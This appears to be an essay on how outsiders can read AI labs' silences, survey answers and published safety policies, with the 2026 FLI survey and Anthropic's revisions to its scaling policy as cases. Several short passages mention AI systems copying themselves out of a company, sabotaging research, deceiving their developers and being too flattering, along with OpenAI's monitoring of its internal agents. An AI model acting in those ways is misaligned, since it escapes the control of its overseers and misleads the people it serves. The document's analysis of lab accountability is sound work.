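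For silence to be revealing, the public must also know that the lab has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release would not affect their company's future earnings. One answer, as *Certification Design with Common Values* summarises his result, is that sellers of poor goods can hide among sellers who don't know the quality of their own goods.

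Suppose half of all labs have never had the safety audit, and that these labs would also average 60 if audited. Audited labs that scored 90 or 60 publish their results, and those that scored 30 stay silent. The average among all silent labs, including the unaudited ones, is then 52.5, so an outsider who assumes a silent lab is average overestimates a lab with 30 by 22.5 points. If only one lab in ten had skipped the audit, the average would be 37.5, and the overestimate would fall to 7.5 points.

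An asker can deal with this by first asking "Have you run this test?" and then "What did you find?" A lab that says yes to the first question can no longer pretend not to know the result. But a lab that expects the second question may decide not to run the test. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a duty to disclose all findings leads a drug company to do fewer studies of side effects. "We haven't tested for that" is a candid answer, but it doesn't excuse a lab that had promised to run the test.

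The unraveling also requires that disclosure not harm the lab, and it often does. It can put security and trade secrets at risk, and a frank account of an accident might help someone suing the company. Suppose publishing a score hurts a lab as much as losing 20 points. The lab with 90 still publishes, because a net 70 is better than the average of 60. The public then rates the two silent labs at 45. The lab with 60 would net only 40 by publishing, so it stays silent and the unraveling stops.

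A reader who assumes the worst about both silent labs will underrate the middle one by half. But if the public had assumed the worst from the start, the middle lab would have published, because publishing would have left it with a net 40 and silence with 30. Scepticism is sometimes unfair to a silent lab, but it also gives labs a reason to speak.

A lab can also have reason to withhold a good result. Dranove and Jin note that a seller may withhold a high score for fear of having to disclose a lower one later. A lab that announces a year without security incidents will face questions if it omits the figure the following year. Sometimes a whole industry has reason to keep quiet. Cigarette makers did not advertise that some cigarettes were less harmful than others, since this would have drawn attention to the harm they all did. The lab whose model is least useful to a bioweapon maker may be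 reluctant to advertise that for the same reason.

Finally, the audience must notice the silence. Suppose 40% of people notice that a lab hasn't published its score and assume it is 30, while the rest assume the lab is average, at 60. The silent lab's average rating is then 48, so a lab that would score below 48 gains by not publishing. Restaurants did not usually display their hygiene reports until regulators made them. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average when it discloses nothing, and people may feel the same way about the maker of a chatbot they like. Some labs have left whole safety questionnaires unanswered, and most of their customers probably never heard about it.

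### An experiment on reading silence

Even people who notice silence may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. One player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

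The game satisfies the conditions for unraveling. Revealing the number is free, the receiver knows the sender has it, and a blank is impossible to overlook. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they see a blank.

The senders revealed high numbers but withheld low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the blanks. A receiver who guesses 2 after a blank rewards every sender who hid a 1 and gives a sender with a 2 no reason to reveal it. How much the senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

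The excessive trust appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback, and members of the public rarely get any. A lawsuit or leak may take years to reveal what a lab withheld, and by then few people remember who asked about it. An asker can supply some of the missing feedback by keeping a dated list of unanswered questions and checking it when new facts emerge. If a lab's past silences turned out to conceal bad news, its next silence deserves more suspicion.

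The game leaves out the excuses that a real company has. Executives who take live questions from outsiders have many such excuses, and economists have studied large numbers of their answers.

### What happens on earnings calls

Executives of listed companies regularly discuss their results with financial analysts on conference calls, where everyone can hear which questions the executives avoid. Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen (2010), in *Does Silence Speak?*, found that managers regularly left questions unanswered and that investors seemed to treat this as bad news. The best predictors of an unanswered question included the company's size, age and performance, its risk of being sued, and how much the chief executive's pay depended on the share price.

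In *Non-answers during conference calls* (2019), Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina wrote a program to find non-answers in about two million question-and-answer pairs from 2002 to 2015. It flagged about 11% of the answers, a rate that was stable over time and similar across industries. Most of the non-answers were refusals ("we do not disclose those numbers") or claims to be unable to answer ("I don't know"). In a smaller group, the manager offered to discuss the matter after the call. The 11% is a rough figure because, when checked against human judgements, the program caught 79% of the real non-answers, and about four in ten of the answers it flagged were flagged wrongly.

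Wöbbeking's *Analysis of earnings calls* describes a study of 1.2 million answers in which share prices fell shortly after executives dodged questions or gave muddled replies. Insuring against a further fall also became more expensive. This shows that investors treat a non-answer as bad news, but it doesn't prove that the executives were hiding anything.

The circumstances in which managers decline to answer suggest that some are hiding bad news and others are protecting secrets. Gow and colleagues found more non-answers where competition was stronger, especially to questions about products, which looks like managers protecting trade secrets. To check that competition was the cause, they used the growth of Chinese imports into other rich countries to estimate the pressure on American firms, and got the same result. In a later version of the paper, *Non-answers during Conference Calls* (2023),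 they found that questions about performance also tended to draw non-answers, but less so when the news was good, which looks more like managers hiding bad news.

Companies were more forthcoming when they needed something from their audience. They gave fewer non-answers in the year before raising money, and financially distressed firms became more open after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. But managers were less likely to answer questions about future performance before selling shares or bonds, when a wrong forecast could get them sued. An AI lab may also be most willing to talk while it is seeking investors or a favourable law, although its lawyers will then be especially wary of predictions. Outsiders would do better at such a time to ask what the lab has already done.

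In the 2023 version, questions were more likely to draw non-answers if they were complex, uncertain or negative in tone, or if they demanded detail. There are therefore fewer innocent explanations when a lab doesn't answer a short, neutral question about one fact than when it declines a hostile question in four parts, which even a sincere lab has several reasons to do.

Suppose 50% of genuine labs and 55% of performative ones would refuse to describe their training methods. A refusal would lower an asker's confidence that the lab is genuine from 50% to only 48%. Now suppose she asks whether the board's safety committee has met this year, and that 5% of genuine labs and 30% of performative ones would refuse to say. A refusal would lower her confidence to 14%. (These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones.)

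### Lessons from research on interviewing

*Outsmarting the Liars* (Vrij et al., 2009) tested whether unexpected questions make lies easier to detect. The researchers interviewed the two members of each pair separately about a restaurant lunch. Some pairs had eaten together and others were lying about it. The researchers expected the liars to have prepared for the usual opening questions, so they added surprises, such as a request to draw the restaurant's layout. The liars' answers to these matched each other less well than the truth-tellers' did. By comparing the answers, the researchers could classify up to 80% of the pairs correctly, and the drawings worked best.

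Later results were less encouraging. In *Unanticipated Questions Can Yield Unanticipated Outcomes in Investigative Interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) found that interviewers who asked surprising questions still judged honesty no better than chance. The surprising questions did help people who read the transcripts afterwards. An outsider comparing a lab's written replies is in much the same position as those readers.

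A second technique relies on what liars leave out. In *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014) asked people to write a true or false account of a recent half-hour. The liars included fewer details that an investigator could check, such as the name of someone who had been with them. Verschuere, Bogaard and Meijer (2021) pooled the studies of this method and found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details by about half a standard deviation. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff halfway between them would classify only 60% of people correctly. A score above that cutoff would be 1.5 times as likely to come from a truth-teller as from a liar.

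Questions lose most of their surprise when a legal department drafts the reply, because the lawyers have days to prepare and, unlike liars questioned separately, can consult each other. An asker can still compare sources by putting the same factual question to the press office, an executive at a public hearing and the lab's external evaluator. Contradictions are worth pursuing, but they are weak evidence of lying, because people in a large company often don't know what their colleagues are doing.

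Looking for checkable detail works better with written answers, since the reader has time to check them. But lawyers also remove names and dates from honest answers, because the company might have to defend each one in court. A fair test therefore compares a lab's safety answers with its statements on other subjects. If a lab publishes exact figures for its customers and its coding scores but won't give the month of its last safety audit, general legal caution doesn't explain the difference.

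The liars in these studies were also describing past events. Even an honest promise about next year contains almost nothing to check. Asking "When did you last delay a launch for safety reasons?" gives a truthful lab the chance to offer a date, unlike asking "Would you delay a launch?"

### How to classify a reply

Before sending a question, the asker should write down the kind of fact that would answer it, such as a name, a date or a plain yes or no. The table gives four invented replies to the question "Has anyone outside the company tested your newest model for help with biological weapons?"

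| Kind of reply | Example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "We don't comment on evaluations." | Ask for the reason. Assume the worst if the lab must know the answer and could safely give it. |
| Deflection | "We published a new safety policy in May." | Repeat the question once, word for word. Treat a second deflection as a refusal. |
| Vagueness | "We work with a range of external partners." | Assume the least impressive fact that fits the words. |
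| Justified "we cannot say" | "Yes, a government institute tested it in March. We can't publish the results because they show which steps the model helps with." | Accept the gap, and check with the institute that the test took place. |

A deflection answers a different question, while a vague reply stays on the subject but would be true whatever the facts were. For example, the lab in the third example could have a range of external partners even if none of them had tested for biological weapons.

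A refusal is harder to tell from a justified "we cannot say", because a lab can cite security in either case. The asker can check two things. The first is whether the reason fits the fact withheld. The results of a weapons test could help an attacker, but its date could not. The second is whether the lab will answer a narrower question that the reason doesn't cover, such as "Did the test finish before the launch?" An answer shows that the lab's secrecy has limits. If the lab won't answer that either, and a rival has already published the same kind of date, the asker should treat the reply as a refusal.

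## What labs said when outsiders sent them questions

Outsiders have often sent AI labs written questions, and how much the labs answered depended a good deal on who asked. A blogger's email got almost nothing. An institute that grades the labs got several frank admissions, and a state official with power over OpenAI's plans got a fact that reporters had been unable to establish.

### An emailed list of questions in 2024

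In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on their safety practices using public information. When he couldn't find the information he needed, he sent questions to several labs. A week later he published most of the questions in *Questions for labs* (2024).

| Company | Some of the questions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect a fifth director last autumn, as Vox reported it would? Can shareholders abolish the Trust? Did outside experts test Claude 3 for dangerous abilities before release? |
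| OpenAI | What would staff work on during a safety pause, and could the company afford one? Do its deployment safeguards cover models that only its own staff use? |
| Google DeepMind | What powers do its safety councils have? Can Google overrule DeepMind? |
| Meta | Is there a level of danger at which it would stop releasing model weights? |
| Microsoft (which he failed to reach) | What triggers a review by the safety board it shares with OpenAI? |

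He also asked several labs whether they had promised the British government early access to their models, as Politico had reported. And he asked whether they could promise not to use non-disparagement agreements, which caused a scandal at OpenAI soon afterwards.

Some of the questions were complaints, such as Stein-Perlman's about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. He thought Anthropic was getting more credit for the Trust than the public facts justified, because it hadn't explained how shareholders could change or cancel the arrangement. He wrote that, for all the public knew, Google and Amazon could do so at will.

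One person replied, in a personal capacity, and answered none of the questions. A week without answers is weak evidence against anyone, though, because the list was long and much of it was technical or critical in tone. One commenter thought it would be a terrible idea for Anthropic to say in writing what it owed its investors without consulting its lawyers at length. Stein-Perlman replied that he hadn't tried hard to get answers and wasn't trying to shame the labs, but he hoped that answers to such basic questions already existed in writing somewhere. A few of the questions were easy, such as the one about the fifth director, which Anthropic could have answered by giving a name or saying no.

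Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, later sent Stein-Perlman feedback and corrections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised tests for dangerous abilities every three months "during model training and fine-tuning", and Stein-Perlman was disappointed that it didn't mention testing after release. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a simple drafting error". He said the next version would correct it and that Anthropic had already been acting on the intended meaning. He also said the company had recently formalised a way for staff to report breaches of the policy. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48 and noted that most of his questions were still open. No other lab had sent him a substantive correction.

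Outsiders could check the next version for the new wording, but they had only Anthropic's word that the tests had been happening. Still, the website's criticism drew out facts that the emailed questions had not. One case proves little, but it suggests that outsiders could learn more by publishing a provisional answer, such as "we found no promise to test after release", and inviting the lab to correct it.

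In the discussion under the post, one commenter wanted more questions about politics, such as whether OpenAI had lobbied against the EU's AI Act and what each lab was spending its lobbying money on. Stein-Perlman replied that he was not sure of the "theory of change" for listing such questions, meaning how it would lead to better conduct. He also argued that a lab could honestly support a law in public while privately trying to fix its flaws. The commenter answered that dealings with governments were among the most credible ways for a lab to show its commitment, and that a lab with slightly worse internal rules but a better influence on legislation might be the more responsible one.

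Stein-Perlman later withdrew part of his reply as misleading. He concluded from reports by Time and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta had privately lobbied to make the Act worse, and that this was inconsistent with OpenAI's public statements. No lab had told him this, but the commenter's question was useful because it gave him something specific to look up.

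Outsiders couldn't settle some other questions. Anthropic had said that letting METR test a model took significant engineering work, and Stein-Perlman couldn't see why. Commenters disagreed about how expensive it would be to let outside testers fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose). Nobody in the discussion knew enough about the labs' internal systems to say who was right.

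### The 2026 survey

The Future of Life Institute had more leverage than a blogger because it was going to grade the companies. On 20 April 2026, it emailed nine of them a survey of 34 mostly multiple-choice questions for the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about models used inside the company, and nine about safety frameworks, teams and emergencies.

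Companies could skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient. The institute told them that it would publish every response in full and that its expert panel would consider the answers when grading the companies. Submitting a response was also one of the 37 indicators the panel considered, so ignoring the survey could lower a company's grade.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to respond for the first time since the Index's first edition.

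Outsiders learn more when a company stops answering than when it never answers, because something must have changed. They can't tell what changed at xAI. SpaceX had bought the company in February, and the new owners may have cared less about safety or may not have assigned anyone to fill in the form. A company might also see the institute as an opponent, since another of the institute's indicators was whether companies had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

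The institute warns that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The survey therefore shows only what each company was willing to say under its own name with a grade at stake.

### Five questions compared

The table shows how the five companies answered five of the questions, in shortened form.

| Question | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | OpenAI | Z.ai |
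|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have a plan for keeping advanced AI controllable? | Yes, internally | No answer | Yes, publicly | Yes, publicly | Yes, internally |
| Have you implemented your safety framework? | Substantially | Fully | Substantially | In progress | No framework published |
| Did you release the same version that you tested? | Yes | No, after minor changes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
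| Did outside tests finish before broad internal use? | No answer | No answer | Yes | No | No outside tests |
| Must you tell authorities if tests show an unacceptable risk? | No answer | "We aim to", in some cases | No answer | No | Yes, a regulator |

All four companies that answered the question said they had a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The institute's own researchers looked for such plans and found no explicit strategy from OpenAI or Anthropic for controlling AGI, and no strategy from Meta for risks to human survival.

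The companies could say yes because almost any document about safety can count as a plan. OpenAI supported its answer with an essay on its approach to safety, several research posts and its foundation's spending commitments. Meta linked to its safety framework. According to the institute, the framework lists dangers such as models copying themselves but makes no binding commitment to assess or reduce them. Companies with genuine commitments and companies with performative ones can therefore both answer yes. An outsider would learn more by asking for the sentence in the plan that says when the company would stop.

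The companies gave different answers about whether they had implemented their frameworks, but they may have understood the question differently. Google DeepMind said its framework was fully implemented, and explained that everything required by "the policy and the risks we have detected" was in operation. On that reading, a framework can be fully implemented even if the company hasn't yet built safeguards for dangers it hasn't detected. OpenAI may have chosen "in progress" because it had done less, or because it was counting safeguards it didn't need yet. The institute's summary of compliance with the Seoul commitments lists Google DeepMind's implementation as in progress too, despite the company's answer.

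Z.ai's answer is easier to interpret. The company signed the Seoul commitments but told the institute, more than a year after the deadline, that it still hadn't published a framework.

Safety tests are less informative if the company changes the model afterwards. In its comment, Google DeepMind admitted to "very minor fine-tuning changes" between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that it tested and the one it released, and that the summary in the model card hadn't mentioned them. Yet it selected the option for companies that had described all further changes in the model's documentation. It explained that it gave such details in its full reports, such as the one for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, which it considered its last new flagship. The selected option therefore fits the older model but not the newer one, and readers can learn this only from the comment.

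In the published survey, OpenAI's column contains the same explanation about Google's model. This is presumably an editing error, so OpenAI's own answer is unknown.

Companies often let their staff use a new model for weeks before the public can. Meta said that outside testers finished before its staff began using its model widely. OpenAI said that its outside testers finished after its own staff had done so. The institute's summary wrongly says that only OpenAI disclosed this timing, so it is safer to read a survey's replies as well as its summary.

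**Telling the authorities.** The survey asked whether each company had a formal written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities if tests showed a model was too risky to release, even if it never released the model. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Google DeepMind quoted its framework, which says "we aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This amounts to a no, because the framework states an aim rather than a requirement. The answer listed for Z.ai is that the company must promptly tell a regulator.

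State laws don't fully close this gap. California gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours. These include deaths from a loss of control over a model, and cases where a model deceives its developers outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An alarming test result on an unreleased model wouldn't normally have to be reported.

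### Why the admissions are more informative

Every company that answered the plan question gave the same answer. For each of the other four questions, at least one company gave an answer that made it look bad. These admissions are the most useful replies in the table, because a company mainly concerned with its image could have left the question blank.

When asked about internal use, OpenAI admitted that outside testers hadn't finished testing the model before staff started using it widely. In its next reply, it explained why internal use can be dangerous even before the public has access. A model that is very good at hacking, can work alone for long periods and tends to act against its developer's wishes could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research. OpenAI said it was speeding up work on safeguards against this and already monitored its internal coding agents.

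If 60% of candid companies and 15% of image-conscious ones would admit that their outside tests had finished late, then among companies with late tests, an admission would raise the chance that a company is candid from 50% to 80%. (These figures are illustrative too.) It would then be reasonable to give the company's other answers more weight. But a company can admit to late testing without testing any earlier or intending to strengthen its commitments.

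OpenAI also had a practical reason to tell the truth. Its outside testers knew when they had finished, and staff knew when they had started using the model, so either group could have exposed a false answer. Meta's more flattering answer can be checked in a similar way, because Meta named eight organisations that had worked on its tests and a reporter could ask each one when its work ended.

The companies left five of the table's 25 cells blank, four of them in the last two rows. Anthropic must know whether outside tests finished before its staff began using its model widely, and two rivals answered that question without obvious harm, so its silence suggests that the answer is unflattering. But Anthropic skipped most of the questions about outside testing, including harmless ones about how many queries testers could make, and referred the institute to its system cards, so it may have been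 saving time. A follow-up email about the dates would help show which explanation is right.

The institute's recommendations were harder on honest answers than on silence. It advised OpenAI to evaluate risks before broad internal use and to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Anthropic left the questions on both topics blank and received neither recommendation. If graders criticise only the companies that answer, the companies will learn to answer less. The institute could correct this by publishing how many questions each company left blank and asking its panel to treat an unexplained blank as a "no".

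### What the comments and missing explanations add

The survey also asked whether outside evaluators could publish their findings, the question used earlier to illustrate a separating answer. OpenAI selected five options, ranging from publication without its approval to findings that stay internal. It explained in its comments that evaluators need no approval to publish tests they run after a model's release, but do need it for results from before release. Customers can also test a released model, so letting evaluators publish those tests without approval is less generous than it sounds. OpenAI did point to one encouraging case, in which METR published work from before a release and said that OpenAI's review hadn't changed METR's conclusions.

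Anthropic said its evaluators could publish after a company review, which might remove some material. Google DeepMind selected only the option that it had summarised the findings itself, and added that it had the final say on what appeared. Meta didn't answer. None of them reported that evaluators could freely publish what they learned before a launch.

The answers about testers' independence also need careful reading. OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and METR as testers with no financial ties to it, which implies that its other testers, such as Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, did have such ties. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Meta was less forthcoming. When the survey asked about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company, Meta's list began with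 Scale AI, in which it had bought a 49% stake in 2025.

Companies often picked an option without explaining it as the form asked. Anthropic and Meta both said they had substantially implemented their frameworks. The form asked companies that chose this option to list what was missing and when they expected to finish, but neither listed anything. Meta also said its whistleblowing policy was not public. When asked why, it replied that all staff could read the policy and that its code of conduct contained a public summary, neither of which is a reason for withholding the full text. When asked why it hadn't published its plan for AGI, Anthropic linked to a document it had published.

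Z.ai did say it was keeping its plan private because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained. That explains why a plan might change, but not why the public can't see the current one. In each case, the missing explanation would have given outsiders something to check. If outsiders request an explanation separately, a company can't satisfy the request by ticking a box.

The question about emergencies shows how misleading a full set of ticks can be. Z.ai selected all five measures on the list:

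- a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to restrict what a model can do
- a live drill in the past year
- a written emergency plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock rota
- a 24-hour line of communication with government agencies

Z.ai's ticks look like the best answer in the survey, but Z.ai was the only respondent without a published safety framework, and it gave no dates or examples. OpenAI described its arrangements in prose and said that in 2025 it withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had made the model too flattering. Anyone can confirm the withdrawal, so it is stronger evidence than any of Z.ai's ticks. But OpenAI's description doesn't mention a drill, so until OpenAI says otherwise, it is reasonable to assume that it hadn't held one.

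### Questions from people with public authority

Legislators and law officers can impose consequences on a company for a poor answer. In July 2024 five US senators sent OpenAI's Sam Altman a list of questions about safety, including whether the company would honour its promise to dedicate 20% of its computing power to safety research. About ten days later Altman said publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to safety efforts across the whole company.

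OpenAI's reply to the senators seemed to confirm its earlier promise but was less specific. In July 2023, OpenAI had said it would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. "Safety efforts" can include much more, such as stopping a chatbot from giving offensive answers. The senators got a quick reply, but only someone who compared the two statements would notice the change.

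OpenAI's restructuring prompted a longer series of questions. The company began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit business, which the nonprofit controlled and which capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. When Fortune asked for comment in April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson sent a statement that began "Our Board has been very clear". In May the board's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

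A separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned California's attorney general on 9 April. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told him that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. The response was also more informative than most of what OpenAI had told the public. According to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, it revealed that the nonprofit's board would be able to fire the new company's directors, which Bloomberg's reporting had left unresolved. The response did not settle the article's main question, which was whether the people running the company would have a legal duty to put the charitable mission above profit.

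Campaigners put that question to OpenAI directly in the summer of 2025, as one of seven in an open letter. As the advocacy group Encode summarised them, the others concerned:

- whether the nonprofit would lose its power
- whether its board members had financial conflicts of interest
- what would happen to the caps on investors' profits
- whether OpenAI would commercialise AGI
- whether it still stood by its charter
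- what the nonprofit's operating agreement with its for-profit subsidiary said

The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, more than 50 professors and nine former OpenAI team members. Futurism's *Demand and Deliver* quotes their request for "at least a basic level of transparency" about OpenAI's legal commitments to the public. Their questions were better than "Do you still care about your mission?" because OpenAI could answer several of them from documents it already had. For example, the operating agreement would show whether the nonprofit had certain powers.

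OpenAI does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply, but the restructuring it completed that October answered some of the questions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Not for Private Gain's *November Update* said the final terms addressed many of the campaigners' concerns, "though far from all". The campaigners' letters alone could not have made the terms binding, but the attorneys general required most of the improvements, so OpenAI could not weaken those without risking legal action.

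The foundation received roughly 26% of the new company in exchange for its charitable assets, but as of July 2026 no independent appraiser had confirmed that this was a fair price, according to an article in Fortune (2026). California's attorney general had approved the restructuring on condition that the foundation continue to operate as a genuine nonprofit, and his office was still investigating OpenAI in July. A public records request made for the article revealed the investigation. The attorney general's office, unlike OpenAI, is legally required to respond to such requests.

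## How to read a safety policy without technical knowledge

Anyone can question the text of a company's published safety framework, even if the company doesn't answer letters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has 21 pages, including passages on classifiers, red-teaming and model weights. A lay reader can skip much of this technical material, because the strength of a promise usually depends on ordinary words such as "will", "may", "until" and "appropriate".

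### Six questions for any clause

A reader can ask the same six questions about every promise in a framework:

1. What triggers it? People can agree on whether a date has passed more easily than on whether a risk is "significant".
2. Who decides that this has happened? It could be the managers who want to launch the model, the company's board or someone outside.
3. What must the company then do? A company that "will consider" stopping has promised only to think about it.
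4. By when? Without a deadline, a company can delay for years and never break its word.
5. Who outside the company can check? Some promises leave a public trace, such as a report, while others concern events that only staff can see.
6. How can the company change the clause? The easiest way to avoid breaking a promise is to rewrite it first.

The table applies these questions to two promises. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months. Amazon promises in its framework, which METR quotes, that if a model crosses a critical threshold in testing, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards".

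| Question | Anthropic's Risk Reports | Amazon's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The calendar | Test results that show a model has crossed the threshold |
| Who decides? | Nobody needs to | The clause names nobody |
| What must happen? | Anthropic publishes a report with listed contents | The team applies whatever safeguards are "appropriate" |
| By when? | Within six months of the last report | The clause gives no deadline |
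| Who outside can check? | Anyone | Nobody, from this clause alone |
| How can it change? | The board approves a new text after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Amazon can update its framework |

Anthropic's clause is firmer on almost every row, but it only requires a document. Amazon's clause covers what happens to a dangerous model, which matters more. METR also found conditions for halting deployment in Amazon's framework, so this clause is only part of what Amazon promises.

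Many clauses are firm in one part and loose in another. OpenAI's policy bans releasing a model at its "High" threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", but OpenAI decides when that has happened. A reader should look for the loosest word in a clause, because a company under pressure can rely on it. The introduction to xAI's framework, for example, describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which doesn't commit xAI to using them.

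### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

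The promise would have done well on most of the six questions. It had a trigger (a level of ability), a consequence (a pause) and a time limit (before the next level). Its weak points were that Anthropic judged its own models and could rewrite its own policy.

Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times.

| Version | Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months, and replaced some specific testing rules with general ones |
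| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold, and dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stopped requiring one level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
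| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Let Anthropic limit fully unredacted Risk Reports to 200 or more employees, and required it to disclose redactions |

Some of these changes, such as the Trust's new powers, made the policy stricter, while others made it easier to comply with. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026), and the new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing.

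Dates can help a reader who can't judge the technical reasons for a change. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy no longer required the company to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger from models at that level of capability was misuse by many people, which a theft would do little to increase. A lay reader can't easily assess that argument, but can see that Anthropic relaxed the standard the same month it first had to meet it.

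Anthropic keeps old versions of its safety policy online, with marked-up comparisons for several of the smaller revisions. It lists none for version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite. A reader can make a rough comparison by searching that version and the previous one for "pause" and "delay" and reading the surrounding sentences.

### What replaced it

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that can automate research, for example, it recommends that developers protect their models even against the best-resourced states and against their own chief executives. Anthropic's own plan at that stage includes ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development and tests of how its models behave. Anthropic aspires to follow the industry recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

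The company also promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must say whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and why. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

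Some of the non-binding goals are easier to check than the old promise was. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026, to find ways around its own weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026. Anyone can compare the two dates, although Anthropic assessed the result itself.

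The rules on outside review are harder to read because they depend on a definition. Review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at other times.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI is speeding up AI progress enough to fit two years' worth of normal progress into one. If normal progress is a ninefold gain per year, the second test would require a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

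In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this test would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress constant. The same definition also determines when Anthropic must delay a model, so a reader who skips it could misread several promises.

### Anthropic's reasons

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies could finish.

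Anthropic also said that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

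Its broader argument was that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

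How convincing this is depends on how much influence a company would lose by falling behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says a company sets a stronger example when it is ahead, but concedes that it can still set one from behind. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's approach encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers far from adequate.

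### Karnofsky's account of the pressure

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the rewrite, had another reason for changing it. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop or slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous abilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

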